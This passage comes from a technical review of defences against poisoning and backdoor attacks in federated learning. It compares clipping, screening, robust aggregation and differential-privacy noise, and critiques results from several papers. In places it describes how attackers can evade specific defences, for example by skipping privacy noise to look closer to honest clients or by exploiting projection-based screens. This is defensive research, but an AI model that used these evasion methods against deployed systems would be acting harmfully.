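Fenaux and colleagues call the three successful combinations undefeated, but this only means that their ASRs stayed below 50%. These combinations mostly had ASRs of 3% to 4% against attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. The 35.5% for Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning is about ten times that, so the backdoor still worked on more than a third of the images. That would be a serious failure for a malware detector or a medical classifier.

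The claim also covers only the attacks they tried. Against each combination, they used the attack they had designed against its Type 1 defence on its own. They argue that an optimal attack on that defence is also optimal against the combination, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that gets through.

This argument has two weak points. The paper doesn't prove that its attacks are optimal, even against the Type 1 defences. Also, backdoors from two updates with the same deviation may not survive fine-tuning equally well, because durability also depends on which weights are changed. Neurotoxin exploits this. It failed against all three combinations, with ASRs below 4%, but the attacker in that test didn't adapt it to the defence.

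The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the conjecture, namely that adding removal to a screen made known strong attacks much less effective on small image models. Fenaux and colleagues leave audio and text, which are probably harder, to future work.

### Discarding or clipping a long update

The results suggest that it matters whether a defence excludes clients or only limits their influence, but some defences are hard to classify this way. The simplest example is a server that discards every update longer than a set bound. Sun and colleagues considered this defence in 2019 and treated it as equivalent to clipping, because an attacker who knows the bound will always stay within it.

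The equivalence depends on what the attacker knows, and it doesn't extend to honest clients. Suppose ten clients take part, the bound on update length is 3, and one honest client sends an update of length 4. An attacker who doesn't know the bound sends one of length 60. If the server clips both updates, each can move the average by 0.3. If it discards them, it stops the attacker but loses the honest client's contribution. An attacker who knows the bound sends an update of length 3, which the server accepts unchanged under either rule. Discarding slightly increases this attacker's influence, because removing the honest client's update leaves nine in the average instead of ten.

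Sun and colleagues mention that the server could also choose the bound at random. An attacker would then have to risk rejection or send a shorter update than necessary, so the two methods would no longer be equivalent even for a well-informed attacker.

Discarding applies the same fixed rule to every update, as perturbation does, but removes suspicious clients, as screening does. It can be classed as either, depending on which property matters more for the purpose at hand.

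### Clipping at the median length

Clipping each update at the median length of the round's updates excludes no client, but the bound depends on what the other clients send.

Attackers can use this to move the bound. With 12 honest clients and eight attackers, the median is midway between the 10th and 11th shortest updates. If all the attackers send very long updates, the bound falls between the honest clients' 10th and 11th shortest, and the server clips only two honest updates. If they all send very short ones, the bound falls between the honest clients' 2nd and 3rd shortest, and the server clips ten. Attackers can move the bound considerably within the range of honest lengths, but they can't push it outside that range while they remain a minority.

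It still makes sense to call this perturbation, since the server forms no opinion about which clients are malicious.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately, so they don't evaluate updates as a whole. If three clients send (1, 5), (3, 1) and (5, 3), the median is (3, 3), which none of them sent. A client can supply the result for one weight and have no effect on another.

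*BackFed* tested a single-round attack with boosted updates and a 300-round attack without boosting, both using a fixed trigger. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each.

| Defence | Boosted, one round, CIFAR-10 | Repeated, CIFAR-10 | Repeated, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 66.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 85.6% |
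| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 26.4% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

(FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters divided by writer.)

The trimmed mean behaved much more like clipping than like Krum. It stopped the boosted attack but not the repeated one, against which it did worse than plain averaging. This may be because the malicious values lay within the honest range, so trimming removed honest values that would have offset them. The server's learning rate may also have affected the comparison, because *BackFed* found that this rate changes how quickly a backdoor takes hold.

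The median was less consistent, but it sped up recovery from the repeated CIFAR-10 attack. Once the attack ended, the ASR fell below 50% after six rounds with the median, compared with 127 with clipping and 263 with plain averaging.

*BackFed* explains that Krum failed against the boosted attack because the boosted updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum chose one of them. That should happen only if a round contains more attackers than Krum allows for. The failure therefore does not necessarily contradict Fenaux and colleagues' proposition that Type 1 defences do better against far updates, because the proposition assumes an honest majority. It does show how much the proposition depends on having that majority in each round.

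Limiting the shift in each weight separately can still allow a large total shift. If attackers shift the median by 0.0003 in each of a million weights, the total shift has length $0.0003 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.3$. Fenaux and colleagues say this accumulation is why two attackers could break median-of-means, and it may also explain why fine-tuning helped so little there.

Some methods use both approaches. In their survey of the federated learning life cycle, Li and colleagues describe Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly to choose a set of clients and then takes a trimmed mean of their updates. The first step screens clients, and the second limits any extreme values that remain.

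### Soft weights

A server can also give suspect clients less weight instead of excluding them. In FLTrust, which Li and colleagues also describe, the server trains its own model on a small clean dataset each round and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. If three clients have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, weights proportional to these scores would be 56%, 38% and 6%.

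FLTrust also rescales clients' updates to the length of the server's own update, so an attacker gains nothing by enlarging a malicious one. It therefore combines soft screening with a uniform limit on length, and counts as a hybrid even though it may never remove a client completely.

Gai and colleagues' tests show the drawback of soft weights. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust reduced a simple backdoor's ASR only from 96.1% to 84.8%, while FLAME reduced it to 3.6%. FLTrust may have left malicious clients with too much weight. The clients' non-IID data also made its task harder, because an honest client with unusual data may send an update that differs from the one computed on the server's small dataset.

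These cases suggest that the division between perturbation and screening combines two separate properties:

| Method | Does a client's treatment depend on other clients' updates? | Can the server exclude or down-weight a whole client as suspect? |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping at a fixed bound | No | No |
| Clipping at the median length | Yes | No |
| Median, trimmed mean | Yes | No, only its values for particular weights |
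| Discarding long updates | No | Yes |
| FLTrust | Mainly on the server's data | Yes |
| Multi-Krum | Yes | Yes |

Fixed clipping and Multi-Krum differ in both properties, which makes them clear examples. For the methods in between, the second property seems more useful because it matches the fine-tuning results and determines whether an honest client can lose its influence. The first matters mostly for compatibility with secure aggregation.

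### Sorting defences by stage

A more established classification sorts defences by when they act. The 2023 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* distinguishes anomaly detection before aggregation, robust training during aggregation and restoring the model afterwards. Raj P V and colleagues use a broader version that also covers training data and malicious servers.

Researchers disagree about the stage at which a defence acts, as well as the family it belongs to. *BackFed* puts weak differential privacy after aggregation, since the server adds noise to the combined model. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) puts defences based on differential privacy during aggregation. *BackFed* also lists Krum as acting during aggregation but evaluates Multi-Krum with the detectors that act before it, although the two differ only in how many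 updates they keep. It places FLAME before aggregation, which fits FLAME's clustering step but not its addition of noise.

The stage at which a defence acts determines what information it needs. A defence that acts after aggregation needs only the combined model, so it can work alongside secure aggregation. Clients can also prove cryptographically that their updates stay within a length bound without revealing the updates. Clipping with fine-tuning could therefore run in a system where Krum would be difficult to use. This combination raised the number of attackers needed from one to four.

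The three classifications suggest different combinations:

- **Perturbation and screening** suggest adding clipping and noise to a screen, as FLAME does. This helped against many fixed attacks, but two full-information attackers were enough to break FLAME.
- **Stages** suggest choosing defences that act at different points so that they don't interfere. FLAME does this too, since it filters clients first and adds noise last, so acting at different stages doesn't guarantee that two defences stop different attacks.
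- **Deviation** suggests pairing a defence against far updates with one against close updates. It correctly identifies FLAME's weakness and explains why adding fine-tuning helps, but it doesn't predict that clipping with fine-tuning will fail at four attackers while Krum with fine-tuning survives eight.

Raj P V and colleagues recommend "carefully selected hybrids" over any single mechanism. On the present evidence, the most promising hybrid is a screen followed by removal. The perturbation–screening division is the reason for choosing a screen first, and the deviation theory is the reason for choosing removal second. Clipping could still be worth adding, since FLAME with fine-tuning had the lowest ASR of the combinations on CIFAR-10, though it also had the lowest accuracy.

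## Whether privacy noise and screening can work on the same updates

A server may face two attackers at once, one who poisons the model and one who tries to extract clients' data from their updates. Screening can be used against the first and noise against the second, but screening relies on honest updates resembling one another, and noise makes them look unrelated. How badly the two defences interfere depends mostly on who adds the noise and when.

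### What client-side noise does to distances

Suppose every honest client adds independent Gaussian noise $n_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the $d$ weights in its update. The expected squared distance between two honest clients becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (\Delta_i + n_i) - (\Delta_j + n_j) \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 + 2d\sigma^2$$

Adding independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of $d$ weights raises the expected squared distance between two clients' updates by $2d\sigma^2$, because each client contributes $\sigma^2$ per weight and the cross terms average to zero. With $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$, the increase is 200. If honest updates lie about 1 away from their mean, the squared distance between two of them is about 2 without noise and 202 with it, so noise accounts for about 99% of the squared distance that the screen measures.

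Now add an attacker who shifts its update by 5 from the honest mean, which is easy to spot without noise.

| Squared distance between | No noise | Everyone adds noise | Only honest clients add noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest clients | 2 | 202 | 202 |
| An honest client and the attacker | 26 | 226 | 126 |

The attacker's update still stands out if the attacker adds the noise too. All the distances rise by about 200, and this increase varies by only about 0.3 from pair to pair because it is a sum over a million weights. Noise at this level alone therefore doesn't prevent a distance-based screen from working.

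But nothing forces the attacker to add noise. If it doesn't, it is closer to the honest clients than they are to one another, and Krum will prefer it. The attacker can now shift its update by about 10 before it looks more distant than an honest client, compared with 1 when nobody adds noise. (An attacker can also fake compliance, as RING does with noise that cancels out in the average.)

Comparing directions has the same weakness. If all honest clients start from the same update of length 1, this noise reduces the cosine similarity between their updates from 1 to about 0.01. An attacker who adds no noise can send an update 84 degrees away from the original shared update, and it will still be about as similar to the honest clients' noisy updates as those are to each other.

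Stronger noise also hides attackers who do add it. At a variance of 0.01, the noise adds 20,000 to each squared distance and varies by about 28 from pair to pair, which is more than the 24 that separated the attacker from the honest clients. A useful privacy guarantee for a whole client needs much more noise. With clipping at 1, the standard formula requires a standard deviation of at least 4.8 for $\varepsilon = 1$ in a single round ($\delta = 10^{-5}$). The noise then adds about 47 million to each squared distance and varies by about 66,000, while the squared distance between the clipped updates themselves is at most 4.

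### Adding the noise after screening

A trusted server can avoid this by screening the original updates, combining those it accepts and only then adding noise. The screen works as it would without privacy noise, and the final model needs less noise. If 1,000 clients add noise independently, their average contains about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times as much noise as it would if the server added noise once, for the same privacy guarantee to each client.

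The drawback is that the server can read every update. That may be acceptable if a hospital network runs the server under a legal duty of confidentiality, but the approach doesn't protect clients who distrust the server.

Noise added by the server does not interfere with screening, but a screen that can switch abruptly between clients requires much more noise for the same privacy guarantee. With a plain average of $K$ clipped updates, replacing one client's update changes the result by at most $2C/K$. With Krum, the replacement can make the server select a different client, which can change the result by as much as $2C$. For 1,000 clients, Krum could therefore need noise with a standard deviation 1,000 times larger.

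### From incompatibility to a trade-off

In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) concluded that the classical techniques for privacy and Byzantine resilience are incompatible. Their guarantees for combining the techniques directly weaken as the number of parameters grows, making it practically infeasible to train large models. Their experiments on public datasets supported this.

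Krum's original theorem gives a sense of why. For 20 clients with four attackers, the true gradient has to be more than about 9.5 times as long as the typical honest error $s$. Client-side noise increases that error to

$$\sqrt{s^2 + d\sigma^2}$$

With $s = 1$, a million weights and a variance of 0.0001, the error rises from 1 to about 10, so the gradient would have to be longer than 95. Gradients can't be that long if clients clip them to a length of 1.

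This result covers only one way of combining the techniques, and other ways may do better. Zhu and Ling (*Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation*) proposed separating the two problems by robustly aggregating clients' models instead of their gradients.

In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved a lower limit on the error of any method that both tolerates malicious clients and protects honest clients' data, and gave an algorithm whose error matches that limit. The privacy guarantee covers single training examples and doesn't require clients to trust the server.

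Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, restate the error of that algorithm. With $H$ honest clients, $f$ malicious ones, $K = H + f$ in total and gradients no longer than $M$, it is of the order

$$\frac{d}{H\varepsilon^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{K}\,M^2$$

This leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of how much data each client holds.

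- The first term is the cost of privacy. It grows with the number of parameters and shrinks as more honest clients join, because their noise averages out. It remains even if nobody is malicious.
- The last term is the cost of malicious clients. It remains even without any noise, because the server can't always tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.
- The middle term is the extra cost of wanting both. It disappears if there are no attackers or if $\varepsilon$ is very large.

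With a million parameters, 80 honest clients, 20 malicious ones, $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the terms are 12,500, 0.2 and 0.2, though only their relative sizes are meaningful. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the middle term is 100 times the last one, but the first is still far larger than either. For a large model, then, most of the error comes from privacy alone, and the extra error from combining privacy with robustness doesn't have to grow with the number of parameters. This is more hopeful than the 2021 result, but it depends on a specially designed aggregation rule, so it doesn't apply to Krum.

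A small example shows where the last term comes from. Ten clients send one number each, and the server knows that at most two are malicious. Six send 0, two send 1 and two send −1. If the clients sending −1 are malicious, the honest average is 0.25, and if those sending 1 are malicious, it is −0.25. Whatever the server outputs, it will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. In their proof, Allouah and colleagues likewise compare the error for two possible groups of honest clients.

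### Clients that add noise to a running difference

Islamov and colleagues also propose an algorithm of their own, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, for clients who don't trust the server. Instead of comparing single noisy updates, the server compares running estimates that it builds up over many rounds:

1. Each client smooths its gradients over time, which reduces the randomness from training on small batches.
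2. It calculates how far this smoothed gradient is from a running record that it keeps. It clips the difference, adds noise and sends the result.
3. The server keeps an estimate for every client and adds a small fraction of each new message to it.
4. The server applies a robust aggregation rule to the estimates.

The small fraction in the third step makes the noise average out. If the server adds 1/100 of each message over 100 rounds, the standard deviation of the noise in each weight of an estimate is a tenth of that in a single message. The small fraction also makes the estimates respond slowly to new information.

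Earlier proofs often assumed that gradients have a fixed maximum length, which is false even for simple quadratic losses. Islamov and colleagues instead assume that gradients change smoothly as the weights change, that random errors are rarely large, and that honest clients outnumber malicious ones. The honest clients' gradients may differ, but the error bound is larger if they differ a lot at the start of training.

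Their limit on the average squared gradient length grows with

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{H}\,\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{cf}{K}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{cf}{K}}$$

where $c$ describes the aggregation rule and is smaller for better ones. The terms again stand for privacy, the combination and malicious clients. With 20 honest clients, five malicious ones and $c = 1$, the middle term is twice the first, so the attackers triple the part of $R$ that comes from noise.

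Islamov and colleagues seem too generous in calling their analysis essentially tight because the bound has a similar form to the 2023 lower limit. Their combined term contains $\sqrt{d}$, whereas the corresponding term in the 2023 result doesn't depend on $d$. The bound is also weak for large models. With a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 3$, the first term falls below 1 only with more than 111,000 honest clients.

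In the experiments, 20 honest clients trained small networks on handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon$ between 3 and 23 for the privacy of single examples. Malicious clients sent the honest average multiplied by −10 in one attack and trained on wrong labels in another. The method matched or beat two alternatives in every configuration. This is decent evidence that it improves on earlier methods, but neither attack was a backdoor, and the theorem bounds only the error on the main task.

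### Where the combined defence broke down

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, tested a simpler combination called DP-BR-FedAvg. Clients clip their updates and add noise, and the server takes a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 30% of values for each weight.

The task used 12,000 synthetic examples meant to resemble fraud detection or clinical risk scoring. About 30% belonged to the class the model was supposed to find. Training lasted 60 rounds, and five of the 20 clients reversed and doubled their updates. The F1 score below combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds. It is zero for a model that finds none.

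| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain averaging | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Noise only | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean only | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Noise and trimmed mean | 65.1% | 0.119 |

Nayak emphasises that the combination had about four times the F1 score of plain averaging. However, its accuracy was lower than with no defence, and a model that always predicted the larger class would be right about 70% of the time. The trimmed mean helped on its own, but adding noise removed most of the benefit.

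When Nayak added enough noise to bring $\varepsilon$ below about 10, the combination lost its advantage over noise alone. The trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each weight, and strong noise makes that order largely random. Nayak expects Krum to be affected more, since small changes in distance can alter which clients count as neighbours. In a separate test that varied the number of attackers, the trimmed mean broke down as the malicious share approached 30%, the share it trims from each end.

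The privacy at the crossover was probably far weaker than an $\varepsilon$ of 10 suggests. Nayak's formula assumes that a client takes part in a round with probability 1/20, but all 20 clients took part in every round. For the main experiment, the formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 9.3$, but with full participation it gives 186. The Rényi method, which is valid at this noise level, gives about 930. The noise therefore ruined the trimmed mean well before it was strong enough to give meaningful privacy.

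This is one small simulation by a single author, using artificial data and one attack, so the exact crossover won't carry over to other systems. It is still a useful warning against simply chaining the two defences.

### A trusted server with smoothed noise

In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) add the noise at the server. Their algorithm, ByzULDP, protects a client's entire contribution, not just single examples. It assumes that the server is honest and that anyone trying to learn about clients' data is another client or an outsider who sees the published models.

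In each round:

1. Every client clips its gradient to length $C$, smooths it over time and sends the result $m_i$.
2. The server mixes each message with the previous round's noisy aggregate $\tilde{R}$, giving $\beta \tilde{R} + (1-\beta)\, m_i$.
3. It takes the trimmed mean of these mixtures.
4. It adds Gaussian noise, which gives the new $\tilde{R}$, and uses this to update the model.

The second step reduces the effect that any client can have in one round. If there are $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, and $n \ge (2+\nu)f$ for some $\nu > 0$, replacing one honest client's data changes the trimmed mean by at most

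$$\frac{2(1-\beta)C}{n}\sqrt{1 + \frac{4(2+\nu)^2}{\nu^2}\cdot\frac{f}{n}}$$

With 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, and $\beta = 0.85$, this is about $0.00067C$. Without the mixing it would be $0.0045C$. The square root is 2.2 here, so tolerating 250 attackers more than doubles the noise the server must add.

Mixing works much like a moving average of the noisy results, in which independent noise from different rounds partly cancels out. It doesn't change which values the trimmed mean drops, because it shifts and shrinks all of them in the same way. Xiang and colleagues show that without mixing, their error bound keeps growing with the number of rounds, because longer training needs more noise per round to keep the same total $\varepsilon$.

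They also prove that no method can do better than a certain error. If $G$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ, the squared gradient length at the end of training is, in the worst case, at least of the order

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 \;+\; \left(1 + \frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2}$$

The first term comes from malicious clients alone. In the second, the 1 represents the ordinary error from privacy, and $f/n$ the extra error from combining privacy with robustness. Fewer than half the clients are malicious, so the factor $1 + f/n$ stays below 1.5. The error from privacy is inversely proportional to the square of the number of honest clients, but only to their number in the 2023 result. Much of that difference comes from trusting the server, although the privacy guarantees in the two results also protect different things.

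With a million parameters, 1,000 clients, 250 attackers, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the second term is about 80 times the first. If the share of attackers stays the same, the two terms become equal at about 9,000 clients. ByzULDP is therefore better suited to a large network of phones than to a group of 20 hospitals.

Xiang and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, ByzULDP reaches this limit up to constants and a factor that depends on the loss function. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition, and the bound for other losses doesn't match the limit. The proofs also assume that clients take only one training step per round, unlike in FedAvg, and that gradients have a maximum length, an assumption that Islamov and colleagues avoid.

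The experiments used 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, four untargeted attacks, and images of digits and clothing. Each client had only two of the ten classes. With privacy noise, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping kept a meaningful level of accuracy, while the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median did not. Xiang and colleagues point out that, of the rules compared, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping need less noise as the number of clients grows. Turning off the server's mixing reduced accuracy sharply, by more than 30% in extreme cases.

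The network had only about 26,000 weights, so these results are weak evidence about large models. Even at this size, the noise formula at $\varepsilon = 1$ gives a total noise length of about $26C$ in every round, while the honest signal has length at most $C$. Training has to average that noise away over hundreds of rounds. Fine-tuning only LoRA matrices might help with larger models because it reduces $d$, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test this.

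The three algorithms ask for different things:

| | Who adds noise | What the guarantee protects | Must clients trust the server? | Number of clients in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-Clip21-SGD2M | Clients | Single examples | No | 20 honest, plus attackers |
| DP-BR-FedAvg | Clients | A whole client | No | 20, including 5 attackers |
| ByzULDP | Server | A whole client | Yes | 1,000, including 250 attackers |

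The best results for privacy combined with robustness come from methods that limit extreme values, such as the trimmed mean and centred clipping, rather than from screens that exclude whole clients. This makes sense, because removing a whole client can change the result abruptly, which requires more noise. However, these methods are not the ones that did best against backdoors when Fenaux and colleagues added fine-tuning.

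### Screening updates that the server can't read

Secure aggregation avoids the problem of noisy distances, but only because it leaves the server with no distances to compare.

Clipping still works, because clients can prove that their updates are within the bound. Noise also works, because each client can add a share of it. If each of 100 clients adds a hundredth of the required variance, the sum contains the full amount. If 20 malicious clients add none, 80% remains, and the honest clients can allow for this by each adding a quarter more. Krum can't rely on similar proofs, because a client can't prove that its update is close to updates it has never seen.

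One approach is to let the server calculate a few chosen quantities from encrypted updates. *SRFed* (Lu, 2026) does this with functional encryption, in which a key reveals only the result of one calculation on the encrypted data, rather than all the data as an ordinary key would. Here the calculation is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

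SRFed's screen has three main steps:

1. Clients encrypt their models and send them to the server.
2. For each layer, the server calculates the projection of a client's weights onto the corresponding layer of the shared model. This measures how far the client's weights extend in the shared model's direction, and it needs only an inner product.
3. The server clusters clients by their projections, discards the suspicious ones and decrypts only a combination of the remaining models.

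Clients generate the keys without an outside authority. Each client produces part of a key and includes shared random values that cancel in the total, like the masks in secure aggregation.

Decryption uses a convenient property of modular arithmetic. For a large number $N$,

$$(1+N)^m \equiv 1 + mN \pmod{N^2}$$

For example, with $N = 15$ and a hidden result of $m = 4$, the server would see $16^4$, which leaves a remainder of 61 when divided by 225. It subtracts 1 and divides by 15 to get 4. An earlier scheme required the server to solve a discrete logarithm at this point, which is slow.

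Lu reports that SRFed is more efficient than earlier encrypted defences and more robust on non-IID data. It is still likely to send much more data than secure aggregation. If $N$ has 2,048 bits, a common size, each encrypted number takes 512 bytes, while an unencrypted weight usually takes four. If each weight is encrypted separately, a model with a million weights would grow from 4 MB to 512 MB per client, whereas Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol less than doubled the data sent. Packing several weights into one encrypted number could reduce this. The key arrangement may also be fragile, because the shared values cancel only if every client contributes its part.

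The screen also misses any change at right angles to the shared model, because a projection reduces an entire layer to one number. Suppose a layer of the shared model has the weights (3, 4). A client that sends (1, 5.5) has the same projection, 5, as a client that sends (3, 4) back unchanged. Lu considered attackers who flip labels or add random noise. Neither attack is designed to exploit this weakness, but a backdoor attacker who knows how the screen works might exploit it.

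Other systems compare updates under homomorphic encryption, which Lu says requires a lot of computation. LSFL splits each update between two servers so that neither can read it alone, but this adds communication and requires clients to trust the servers not to collude. FLAME uses a cryptographic screen, and IndexGuard compares the positions that changed.

### Poisoning to read other clients' data

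*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a single client that is both the poisoner and the privacy attacker, roles treated as separate so far. This "maliciously curious" client poisons training because doing so makes it easier to reconstruct other clients' data.

The attacker uses only what every client receives. It subtracts one round's shared model from the next to get the combined update. It then searches for artificial images that would have produced a similar update, using a pretrained network to keep them realistic. Since it doesn't know how the server combines updates, it tries several possible rules.

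Reconstruction tends to work better on a poorly trained model, so the attacker also sends harmful updates to slow training. Yue and colleagues tested this with ten clients and non-IID images. When the attacker reversed its updates, the model's accuracy on handwritten digits was 48.1%, compared with 81.4% when it only observed, and the attacker's reconstructions were closer to the real images.

Screening sometimes helped the attacker. If the server keeps only a few updates, the result mixes fewer clients' data. Krum is the extreme case because it keeps only one client's update, which becomes the change in the shared model. Against a client that only listened, all four robust rules tested made reconstruction easier than plain averaging did. But a rule that suited the attack could also improve privacy, as the median did against reversed updates on clothing images.

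Client-side noise also had mixed effects. In the first 20 rounds, stronger noise led to more accurate reconstructions, apparently because it slowed training, but later the strongest noise made them less accurate. Krum with noise did badly on both model accuracy and privacy. On clothing images with backdoor poisoning, it reduced the model's accuracy from 58.9% to 17.6%, and the attacker still reconstructed images more accurately than with no defence.

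Yue and colleagues measured the average difference between real and reconstructed images. A reconstruction that looks like a typical digit can score well on this measure without revealing anything specific about one person's example, so these results don't show that differential privacy failed. But operators shouldn't assume that adding Krum and some noise makes clients' data safer.

Encryption doesn't directly stop this attack, because the attacker reads the shared model, not other clients' messages. The server can address the attack more directly by adding noise before it publishes the model, and ByzULDP's guarantee explicitly covers clients that send malicious messages while watching each round's model. Yue and colleagues tested only noise added by clients, so it is unclear how much server-side noise would reduce reconstruction in practice, or whether the model would still be accurate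 enough to use.
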